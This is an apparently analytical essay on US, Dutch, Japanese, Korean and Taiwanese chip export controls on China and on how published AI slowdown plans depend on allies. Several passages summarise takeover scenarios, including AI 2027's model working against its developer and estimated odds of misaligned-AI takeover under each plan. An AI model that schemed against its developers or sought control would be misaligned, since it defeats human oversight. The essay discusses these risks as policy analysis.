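High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was easier for Chinese companies to stockpile than chipmaking machines, because no country-wide US rule covered it until December 2024 and South Korea had no rule against selling it to them. They bought it in bulk from Samsung. Reuters reported in August 2024 that China had accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

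### TSMC's dies inside Huawei's processors

Taiwan was not part of the January 2023 understanding. The United States controlled TSMC directly through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), as it had since 2020. Dutch or Japanese delays cannot explain how that rule failed.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor supposedly made in China, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain, because it had ordered dies from TSMC that matched Huawei's. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

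Sophgo was not on the Entity List, and foundries do not normally track dies after delivery. Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei held all of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so two million would be enough for one million processors if Huawei could get enough HBM and package them without too many failures.

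Opinions differ on how much TSMC should have known. Chung calls the episode a basic compliance breach. The case against TSMC is strong, because it had to check more than the name on the order. Since October 2022 it had needed an American licence to make a sufficiently powerful AI chip for any Chinese customer, and it had the design files. It had also manufactured Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the 2020 rule took effect. In TSMC's defence, a design file does not fully reveal a finished product's performance, which also depends on memory and packaging.

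In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips at 7 nanometres or below for Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a due diligence rule requiring foundries and packaging companies to treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. For example, an approved designer can vouch for the chip, or a trusted packaging company can confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS said the rule responded to public requests for clearer procedures. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

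Taiwan's own law had not stopped the orders. Allen and Goldston write that Taiwan had partial controls on advanced chips for China and the legal power to restrict individual buyers, but it did not add Huawei to its list until June 2025. For five years the United States had controlled Taiwan's most sensitive exports without a matching Taiwanese rule, and had relied on TSMC to identify its customers.

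### The rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and extended US authority over chipmaking tools made abroad. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of the rule. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List the same day. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

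BIS defined advanced HBM by bandwidth density, the amount of data a memory stack moves per second divided by its area. A stack that covers 100 square millimetres and moves 400 gigabytes per second has a density of 4. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a stack with a density above 2 needed a licence for China, but BIS made an exception for densities below 3.3 if an American or allied company shipped the memory straight to a packaging site and met other conditions. In practice this allowed restricted sales of HBM2, a type introduced in 2016, and blocked everything newer, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Chinese-owned companies in other countries could not buy the newer types either.

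Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in factories that use American tools, so BIS could apply the FDPR to them, and it gave South Korea no exemption. CSIS expected the loss of HBM to be "a devastating blow" to China's AI ambitions. The effect depended on enforcement, on how much memory Chinese companies had already stored, and on CXMT. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List, so it could keep buying some equipment that listed companies could not.

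BIS extended the FDPR to also cover any chipmaking tool containing a chip made with American equipment. If a Japanese company built a deposition tool in Japan with Japanese parts and one small controller chip from TSMC, the whole tool could fall under American law because TSMC uses American machines. CSIS calculated that the rule could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including Chinese ones, though Washington did not expect Chinese companies to obey it.

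BIS applied the new version through two rules. One covered the most advanced tools for any buyer in China. The other covered a much longer list of tools, but only for 16 Chinese organisations, including several SMIC affiliates, that BIS marked with a new footnote on the Entity List. Many of the added tools help with the repeated exposures that SMIC relies on instead of EUV machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then exempted 33 countries from the licence requirements for tools. The list includes Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and most of the rest of the EU, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exemption depends on where a shipment starts, so Tokyo Electron could export from Japan under Japanese law, but a shipment from a plant in Malaysia would need an American licence. CSIS pointed out that this gave ASML, which had threatened in early 2024 to leave the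 Netherlands, less reason to move.

Japan and the Netherlands had earned the exemption by adopting their own controls in 2023, and Washington expected more from them. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had warned both governments they might use the FDPR against Tokyo Electron and ASML if the companies kept giving China access to advanced technology. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memo written the day after the rule appeared, predicted that both countries would announce further controls in exchange for the exemption. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced additional controls on some measuring and inspection equipment, which took effect on 1 April, 120 days after the American rule. The Dutch followed much faster than in 2023, probably because the parties had settled more in advance.

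South Korea and Taiwan had not adopted equivalent tool controls. They also had less to bargain with, since neither had a toolmaker as important as ASML or Tokyo Electron and their big chip companies already had to follow American rules. Washington's main worry about South Korean tools was that companies such as SEMES would sell substitutes for American deposition tools in China. The government officials who spoke to CSIS described the exemption as an incentive for Seoul to join the three-way arrangement.

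CSIS also saw a reason for Seoul to refuse. A government that passes its own controls takes responsibility for them, and China may retaliate. If the United States imposes the controls, South Korean officials can tell Beijing they had no choice, as Japan once could with CoCom's shared list. But an ally that relies on US controls has made no commitment of its own, and the controls last only as long as Washington wants them.

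The US rules were looser for some tools shipped from South Korea than for the same tools shipped from Taiwan. According to Covington's summary, for most of the tools on the longer list, a company needed a licence only if it shipped from outside a group of close partners. BIS includes South Korea in that group but not Taiwan. A Korean company could therefore often ship one of these tools from Korea to a marked SMIC factory without a licence, while a Taiwanese company shipping the same tool from Taiwan needed one. Both needed American permission for the tools that matter most for advanced chips.

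### Repairs and spare parts

The December 2024 rule did little about the machines China already had. A supplier that stops servicing them can reduce a factory's output without any new ban on sales.

In October 2022 the United States restricted Americans from servicing advanced Chinese chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese engineers could still do the work. In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in allied countries, so the rule no longer prevented ASML's American engineers from returning to China. American companies such as Applied Materials still needed a licence to service these factories, so the gap between them and their foreign competitors widened.

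The allies' controls covered goods, software and technology rather than people, and Allen and Goldston found no equivalent of the US persons rule outside the United States. The Netherlands could still restrict ASML's servicing indirectly, by refusing licences for parts and software. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the government planned to let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China expire at the end of the year. ASML was still servicing machines in China in 2025.

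In September 2025 Chhabra, head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, still listed restrictions on servicing and components among the next steps for the United States. He had helped design the Biden administration's controls, and his employer has publicly lobbied for stricter ones, so he had an interest in more restrictions. But he was describing work that his own administration had left unfinished. At the end of 2024 China could no longer legally buy the best chipmaking machines, but foreign engineers could still service many of the machines it already had.

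## 2024 to 2026: what published slowdown plans say about allies

In June 2024, while China was buying almost half of ASML's machines, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It discusses how the United States should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Seven more plans, or sets of plans, had appeared by September 2026. The plans differ on who should slow AI down and for how long, but most depend on China staying behind for a time. Few explain what the governments that control China's access to chips and machines would have to do.

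### Plans from 2024 and 2025

Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to run the most advanced AI work as a national project. He thought the safety of the work could depend on the length of the project's lead. A two-year lead would let the project stop to fix problems, but a two-month lead would leave no time for delay.

In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China's easiest way to catch up was to steal model files and algorithms from poorly guarded American companies, so he put security at those companies first. He also proposed a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear research. It would include Britain because Google DeepMind is based in London, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. He did not say which sales to China the members would give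 up.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with two endings. In the slowdown ending, the leading American company finds evidence that its newest model is working against it and goes back to an older one. The president then merges the rival American projects, which gives the leader about half of the world's AI computing power. China is only about two months behind. *AI 2027* gives China roughly 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026, from smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years behind the best. Export controls explain part of China's shortage, but no Dutch, Japanese or Korean official has to decide anything in the story. The American company keeps Britain, an ally, uninformed.

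A month later Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They compared four futures and favoured one in which governments build the means to switch off dangerous AI and then halt its development worldwide. In the other three, the United States races to superintelligence through a national project, companies keep developing AI under light regulation, or states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The national project depends most on a lead over China, while an international halt would have to include the places that make chips, whether or not they had taken sides between Washington and Beijing.

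In October 2025, Greenblatt sorted plans by how much political will they require. His Plan A needs a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the US government treats extra lead time as one of its top national security priorities, and American developers have one to three years to use for safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of some months for safety, and in Plan D, a few worried employees do what they can inside a company that mostly races. Plan B assumes the one to three years from the start, and its definition does not name any ally that would help secure them.

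In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a late-2025 guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh describes how Plan B might run. The United States builds a lead of at least a year and develops the most capable systems it can still control. It then "burns" the lead by using those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The government works with AI projects that cooperate and sabotages those that don't, most obviously Chinese ones. Marsh lists the chip supply chain and its geopolitics among the things officials need to understand, but names no allied government.

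### Plans from 2026

*2028*, a policy paper that the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, is about gaining a lead rather than using it to slow down. Anthropic reported estimates that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's, and argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon. If "several" means six, the lead would have to at least double to reach that range. Plan B needs the same increase, since Greenblatt and Marsh both have it start with a one-year lead.

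Anthropic proposes stopping chip smuggling, closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines and their servicing, and preventing distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accuses Chinese companies of distilling through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Its paper credits firms in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States with building the technology behind the lead in computing. The paper urges "the US and its allies" to act, but its specific recommendations are for Congress and the American executive branch.

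Anthropic does not propose a slowdown, but it expects a larger lead to give democracies time to set rules for AI and to ease the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly. It competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a 90-page scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence for a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its message as slowing everything down so that the world is ready when superintelligence comes. The announcement of *AI 2040* describes this agreement, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* also sketches what might happen if the United States chose a different course.

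Plans B, C and C+ are the closest of these sketches to a slowdown from a lead. Hamamoto (2026), a Japanese consultant who accessed the site on 4 October, describes all three in *What Is AI 2040?*, an AI-assisted guide. In Plan B the president announces an American-led coalition whose members will get access to frontier AI, and warns that countries outside it will become adversaries. The government merges the main American AI projects under the president's control. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is keeping to its own rules, but get no satisfying answer because it will not admit foreign inspectors. The rivalry with China escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president's advisers are pressing for either a handover of control to AI systems or a step towards war.

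In Plan C the leading company slows down by itself. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea press for an international deal that would also let countries like them run their own frontier projects. The deal fails because China insists on inspecting American data centres and the United States refuses. The leading company pauses, then resumes as competitors close in. Hamamoto searched the whole document and found no other mention of Japan. Japan and South Korea thus appear as governments asking for a deal, and their place in the chip supply chain plays no part in the sketch.

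Plan C+ adds domestic regulation and measures such as export controls, but not sabotage. It is the version closest to the policy that would depend on allied controls.

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimated how long the most dangerous phase of development would last under each plan. This phase runs from AI that can automate coding to AI capable of taking control from people. He estimated that it would last about one year in an all-out race, 1.1 years under Plan C, about a year and a half under Plan C+, two years with cyber sabotage, three with physical sabotage and six under the international agreement.

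His estimates of the chance of avoiding such a takeover rise in the same order, from 25% in a race to 40% under Plan C, 45% under C+, 50% under Plan B and 72% under Plan A. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. His estimate for C+ combines regulation with export controls, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the controls or of the Dutch and Japanese part of them.

Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree with Greenblatt much more about the benefit of a short slowdown. They put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. If Greenblatt is right, a few months already remove most of the danger, and extra months from allied controls would add less. If Larsen and Kokotajlo are right, the United States would need far more time than any of the four governments has yet helped it gain.

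None of the authors thinks a slowdown is the most likely outcome. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of Plan A at 3–15%, Plan B at 8–15%, Plan C+ at 8–25%, Plan C at 10–20% and an all-out race at 25–50%. In Kokotajlo and Rodriguez (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July, the estimate is 5–20%, but it covers Plan A "or something like it". Lawfare advertised another interview in which Kokotajlo explained why he had already changed his estimate.

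The latest of the eight publications is "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The Indian news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), listed the essay's three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. None of the steps includes a task for a particular country.

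| Plan | Who acts | Lead assumed | What keeps China behind | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | US government, through a national project | Years rather than months | Better security at AI companies, and a coalition that controls the chip supply chain | Britain, Japan and South Korea, as coalition members |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, April 2025 | US government and one merged company | About two months | A shortage of chips, partly due to existing export controls | Britain, as an ally kept uninformed |
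| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | All major states, the US alone, companies or rival states, depending on the scenario | Matters mainly for the US national project | An American race to stay ahead, or threats of sabotage | A halt would need the places that make chips |
| Greenblatt's Plan B, October 2025 | US government | 1–3 years | American efforts to extend the lead | None in the definition |
| Marsh's Plan B, late 2025 | US government | At least 1 year | Sabotage | None |
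| Anthropic, May 2026 | US policymakers and unspecified allies | 12–24 months by 2028 | Tighter controls on chips, machines and servicing, and action against distillation | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, as homes of chip companies |
| *AI 2040*, Plan B, July 2026 | US president and a coalition | Whatever sabotage can gain | Sabotage | Coalition members, unnamed |
| *AI 2040*, Plan C+, July 2026 | US government, through regulation | Enough for a slowdown of at least two months | Measures such as export controls | None in the definition |
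| *AI 2040*, Plan C, July 2026 | The leading AI company | Enough for a slowdown of at least one month | The lead that already exists | Japan and South Korea, among those seeking a deal |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI companies, then the industry, then governments | None in the three steps | Nothing specific in the three steps | None in the three steps |

### Which plans depend on allies

Two of the plans need allies to do something new. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on chipmaking machines and their servicing. Anthropic's proposal is more specific, but the phrase "the US and its allies" can obscure which governments would have to act. Stopping Dutch and Japanese engineers from maintaining China's machines would take new decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments, or a US decision to override them. Anthropic does not discuss which.

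*AI 2027* and Plan C+ assume that existing chip controls will stay in place. Of the published plans, these two most clearly depend on allies without saying so, because China's chip shortage in both scenarios rests partly on rules that other governments could loosen. Greenblatt's Plan B is harder to classify because his definition leaves open whether the American effort to extend the lead includes pressure on allies.

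Marsh's Plan B and the Plan B in *AI 2040* use sabotage, which does not depend on export licensing. Plan C and Amodei's first step rely on whatever lead American companies already have. These plans depend less on allies, since the United States could begin them without any allied decision.

Sabotage would still not replace controls, because China could rebuild its stock of chips after an attack, and controls limit how quickly it could do so. If an attack destroyed a third of China's AI chips and its factories needed six months to replace them, the attack would delay China by about six months, or less if China could still get allied machines and spare parts. Physical attacks would also put the suppliers at risk of retaliation, because TSMC's main factories are well within range of Chinese missiles.

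Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040* but is not one of its listed authors, gives a reason for leaving allies out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he writes that all the companies able to design or make AI chips are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and that the two powers would "simply tell" these companies which customers to supply. This assumes an agreement with China, in which Beijing would push in the same direction as Washington. The United States would not have that help if it used its lead to slow down without an agreement.

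The phrase only partly describes how Washington has treated its allies so far. It fits Taiwan in the 2020 Huawei case better than the Netherlands, which adopted its controls on chipmaking machines late and made them narrower than Washington wanted. Alexander's examples are chip designers and factories, such as Nvidia, Huawei, TSMC and SMIC. He doesn't mention the companies that make the machines, over which Washington has had to negotiate most.

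The plans may also leave out allies partly because they are short. Marsh describes his summaries of the four plans as minimal. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the person who wrote the smaller scenarios explains that he went into less detail and ended them without a definite outcome. A fuller Plan B might well have had a chapter on the Netherlands. But the group believes that writing out a plan step by step exposes its weak points, and it has not yet done this for allied controls.

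In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, allies would matter less to a slowdown. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project made the same argument in an August 2026 post, saying that if American companies paused, Chinese ones would have fewer strong models to distil from and fewer leaked algorithms to use.

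The argument is stronger on why China would not overtake the US than on why it would not catch up. During a pause, Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models. Once they caught up, further progress would depend on their own work, which would require chips. The pause might therefore last somewhat longer than the US lead suggests, but nobody has tested how much longer.

### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

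Some people who want a slowdown doubt that export controls would help. Marsh lists controls on AI chips and on chipmaking machines among five policies in which he has little confidence, and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. He worries that a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has more reason to buy from Huawei, whose suppliers can then afford to improve, so each new control would make the next one less effective.

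Marsh thinks the objection is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on machines. Without foreign machines, China struggles to build the factories that would replace foreign chips, so machine controls directly delay its independence. But they also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market, and he suspects that this could outweigh the delay in the long run.

He finds one way of combining the two more attractive. The United States would keep restricting machines but sell China chips with built-in ways to check their location and perhaps what they are doing. Chinese AI companies would then have less reason to pay for a domestic replacement. But the costs would fall unevenly among allies, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers would regain sales through Nvidia's chips while ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to lose sales.

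Anthropic replies that "little evidence suggests" China's drive for self-sufficiency will threaten American and allied leadership in computing. Beijing began its big subsidy programmes, including Made in China 2025 and a national chip investment fund, years before the export controls. Despite the subsidies, China still has no EUV machines and can't make HBM at scale. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps, which forecasts that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

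The early subsidies show that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have added to that push, since Chinese buyers who once preferred foreign suppliers now have to use domestic ones. The roadmap forecast is stronger evidence, but it compares only one Chinese company with one American company and depends on both keeping to their announced plans.

Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. If he is right, relaxing the controls would give China more computing power without weakening its chipmakers. But executives who want to buy American chips have a strong incentive to say this.

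A related objection is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Anthropic answers that companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. It expects the advantage of having more computing power to grow as AI models do more of the research. This is plausible for large improvements, although DeepSeek managed to train R1 on H800 chips.

Chinese companies can also use American chips in data centres abroad, which none of the four governments could prevent by restricting sales to China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of a chip but not remote use of it. Closing this gap is mainly a task for Washington and the countries that host the data centres.

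The objection matters less if dangerous AI arrives soon, because a chip shortage affects training runs at once, while a new chip industry takes many years to build. Marsh therefore thinks chip controls are probably useful for Plan B if powerful AI comes soon. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, China would feel most of the shortage during a slowdown and gain most of its independence in chipmaking afterward. If automation came ten years later, the opposite could happen. The early date is less reassuring for Plan A, because its agreement would have to last through the 2030s, when a Chinese chip industry developed under the controls might be mature.

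### Whether controls make a deal less likely

Most of these writers would prefer an agreement with China to a slowdown that relies on a US lead, so they ask whether a larger lead would make an agreement more likely. Marsh uses bargaining theory to set out the case for each answer. Each side compares the deal on offer with what it expects if talks fail. Controls worsen China's prospects without a deal, which gives it a reason to sign, but they also improve America's prospects without one, which gives America less reason to sign.

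Which effect matters more depends on which government is reluctant. If Washington wants an agreement and Beijing is stalling, a larger US lead could persuade Beijing to negotiate. If Beijing is already willing to make an agreement, a larger lead could convince Washington that it doesn't need one. Marsh leaves the question open. He worries most about measures such as preparing to sabotage data centres, which might provoke the attacks they were meant to prevent.

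Anthropic takes the first view, arguing that useful talks on AI safety are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. Alexander's explanation of why China would accept Plan A also fits this view. He argues that China is losing the race, so it would be better off with a tie that both sides could enforce.

The numbers in *AI 2040* partly support the idea that controls would make such a deal attractive. In Plan A the United States receives 35% of the world's AI computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%, so China would have about 36% of the two rivals' combined share. Anthropic cites a study which estimates that with stricter controls the United States would have roughly eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector, leaving China with about 8% of the two countries' total. A Chinese government that believed the study would have much to gain from signing.

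China might still refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the scenario, reports the view of a commentator, Yishan, that China might accept equality with America in AI but not an agreement that locks in American superiority, as a 35–20 split would. Mowshowitz concedes that if Yishan is right, there may be no terms that both governments could accept. He answers that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them happen, and that both sides would gain a lot from this one. That is a reason for hope, but he offers no evidence that China's leaders see it the same way.

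Export controls can also make an agreement harder to check. Each side would need to know where the other's chips are, and Marsh points out that the controls encourage smuggling. Smugglers have little reason to keep records of their customers. The quantities can be large. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

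The AI Futures Project thinks the problem is manageable. Alexander reports its estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's AI chips, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's article, a member of the *AI 2040* team put the chance of a hidden project reaching the level of top human experts before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance of the agreement collapsing or badly weakening by then at about 50%. On these estimates, political failure is a greater danger than smuggled chips.

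Chips that China makes for itself could be harder to trace than smuggled ones, because no American or Taiwanese company would have a record of them. If controls did help China to build its own industry, they would also increase the share of its computing power that foreign companies have no record of. Marsh wants negotiations to start early partly for this reason, since every year of delay gives China a larger domestic supply chain.

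The AI Futures Project has not settled on one view of export controls. A list of useful policies that accompanied Kokotajlo's interview includes "enforcing or repealing export controls". The one-page summary for policymakers that the group added in September 2026 recommends enforcing the existing controls. Enforcing them on chipmaking machines would depend partly on Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions.

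## How fast each country's controls would slow a rival

If a government refuses to sell China a lithography machine, China may lose no computing power for several years, whereas Chinese companies can lose computing power within months if Washington stops them renting chips in foreign data centres. A slowdown that relies on a US lead lasts only until China catches up, so a control adds time only if it takes effect before then.

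### A simple catch-up model

AI researchers often track progress in effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half as many chips, a developer's effective compute doubles without any new hardware. Effective compute grows so fast that researchers count its growth in powers of ten.

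Suppose the United States stops advancing while China trails it by D powers of ten in effective compute. If China gains g powers of ten a year, it reaches the present American level in D/g years. If American developers have about four times as much effective compute as Chinese ones (D = 0.6), China needs about 7 months to catch up at g = 1.0 and about 14 months at g = 0.5. These values are illustrative.

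Chip controls mostly reduce g. Suppose g is 1.0, with half of that growth coming from more and better chips and half from algorithms. Controls that stopped China's hardware growth entirely would cut g to 0.5 and add 7 months, while controls that halved it would cut g to 0.75 and add a little over 2 months.

Controls also slow a rival less the longer they take to work. If the complete cut-off took 3 months to affect China's computing power, China would catch up in about 11 months instead of 14, and if it took 6 months, in about 8. A cut-off that took more than 7 months would not delay China, because China would already have caught up.

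Scott Alexander similarly converted a tenfold compute advantage into a lead of one to two years in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), which implies a g between 0.5 and 1.0. He offered this as a rule of thumb and did not derive it.

The model is crude. It keeps g constant, although AI systems that help with research might raise it. It also doesn't distinguish between having enough compute to train an AI system and having enough to run it for millions of users.

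### How far China trails

Several groups estimate the catch-up time directly by measuring how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Since 2023 an American model has always held the top score, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. A 7-month lag fits D = 0.3 with g = 0.5 as well as it fits D = 0.6 with g = 1.0, so we can't infer from the lag alone how much compute separates the two countries.

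The scores are also imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3, with a confidence interval from 141.9 to 148.4. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers about five and a half months of progress.

The same gap in points can give different gaps in months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about 7 months. Epoch AI likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about 8 months apart. One likely reason is that a sudden American advance widens the gap in points at once, while the gap in months grows only as time passes. These figures compare open models with closed ones, not countries with each other, although the strongest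 open models are mostly Chinese.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 notes that the lag is also hard to measure because a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Companies release models every few weeks or months, which leaves gaps between scores. An analyst can count from the next weaker leader, count from the next stronger one, or compare smooth trend lines, as scaling01 prefers.

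The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses trend lines. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April on mathematics, science, software, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, was about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. It fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

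The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only about 2 months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. Private tests deserve more weight because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper to trailing by about 3 to 6 months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

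The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and had them attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from four months earlier on the tasks and one from almost seven months earlier in the network attack. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns that the newer result does not cover other skills and probably underestimates the Chinese models slightly because the testers did not tune them.

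The narrowing may not have lasted. The institute's comparison did not cover how soon Chinese models would match the large advances that American companies made in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a test of writing working exploits for browser flaws, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best American models. The assessment was preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months.

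One estimate from October 2026 puts China much closer. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put DeepSeek's newest model within 3% of the leader on the public benchmark LiveBench, 81.1 against 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year. A percentage gap in scores is hard to convert into a time lag, especially near the top of a test, where even a large improvement in ability adds few points.

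Later news suggests the opposite. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. Most estimates given in months put the gap between 4 and 8, well short of the one to three years that Plan B assumes. They also cover a period when Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad, which became harder in November 2026.

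### Installed chips and yearly additions

Most chip controls limit the chips China adds each year, not the chips it already has. Suppose, for illustration, that China's AI chips provide 100 units of computing power and that it adds another 100 units a year. If controls stopped all additions today, China would stay at 100 units instead of reaching 150 after six months and 250 after eighteen. Those losses equal 0.18 and 0.40 powers of ten, or about 2 and 5 months of progress at g = 1.0 and twice as much at g = 0.5.

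A developer can also do more training on the same chips by running them longer, or by moving them from serving customers to training. Alexander wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek and Moonshot were still training mainly on smuggled chips and chips that China had stockpiled before the controls.

Yearly additions of compute matter more as they grow. Alexander cites a 2025 projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. These are forecasts, but the wide range suggests that enforcement and American sales policy strongly affect how much compute China adds each year.

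A rule that BIS introduced in November 2026 is an exception to the general pattern, because it can apply to chips already installed in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) said that it wanted to bring remote access to advanced chips into line with the limits on shipping them. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses the controlled chips to give a company with a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses to compare chips. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. An owner who later starts renting existing chips to a Chinese company on that scale also needs a licence.

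### How long each control takes

The table estimates how long each control would take, from the day it comes into force, to leave China with clearly less computing power than it would otherwise have. Several of the delays are rough inferences.

| Control | Estimated delay | Who decides | In force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | Up to 3 months | US, with help from countries that host data centres | Yes, with a transition until February 2027 |
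| Finished AI chips | Under 6 months | US | Partly |
| Foundry output | 4–9 months | US and Taiwan | Yes, for AI chips |
| HBM | 3–12 months, depending on stocks | US and South Korea | Yes, except some older types |
| Servicing | 16–22 months | Netherlands, Japan and US | Partly |
| Immersion DUV machines | About 3 years | Netherlands, Japan and US | Partly |
| EUV machines | More than 4 years | Netherlands | Yes, since 2019 |

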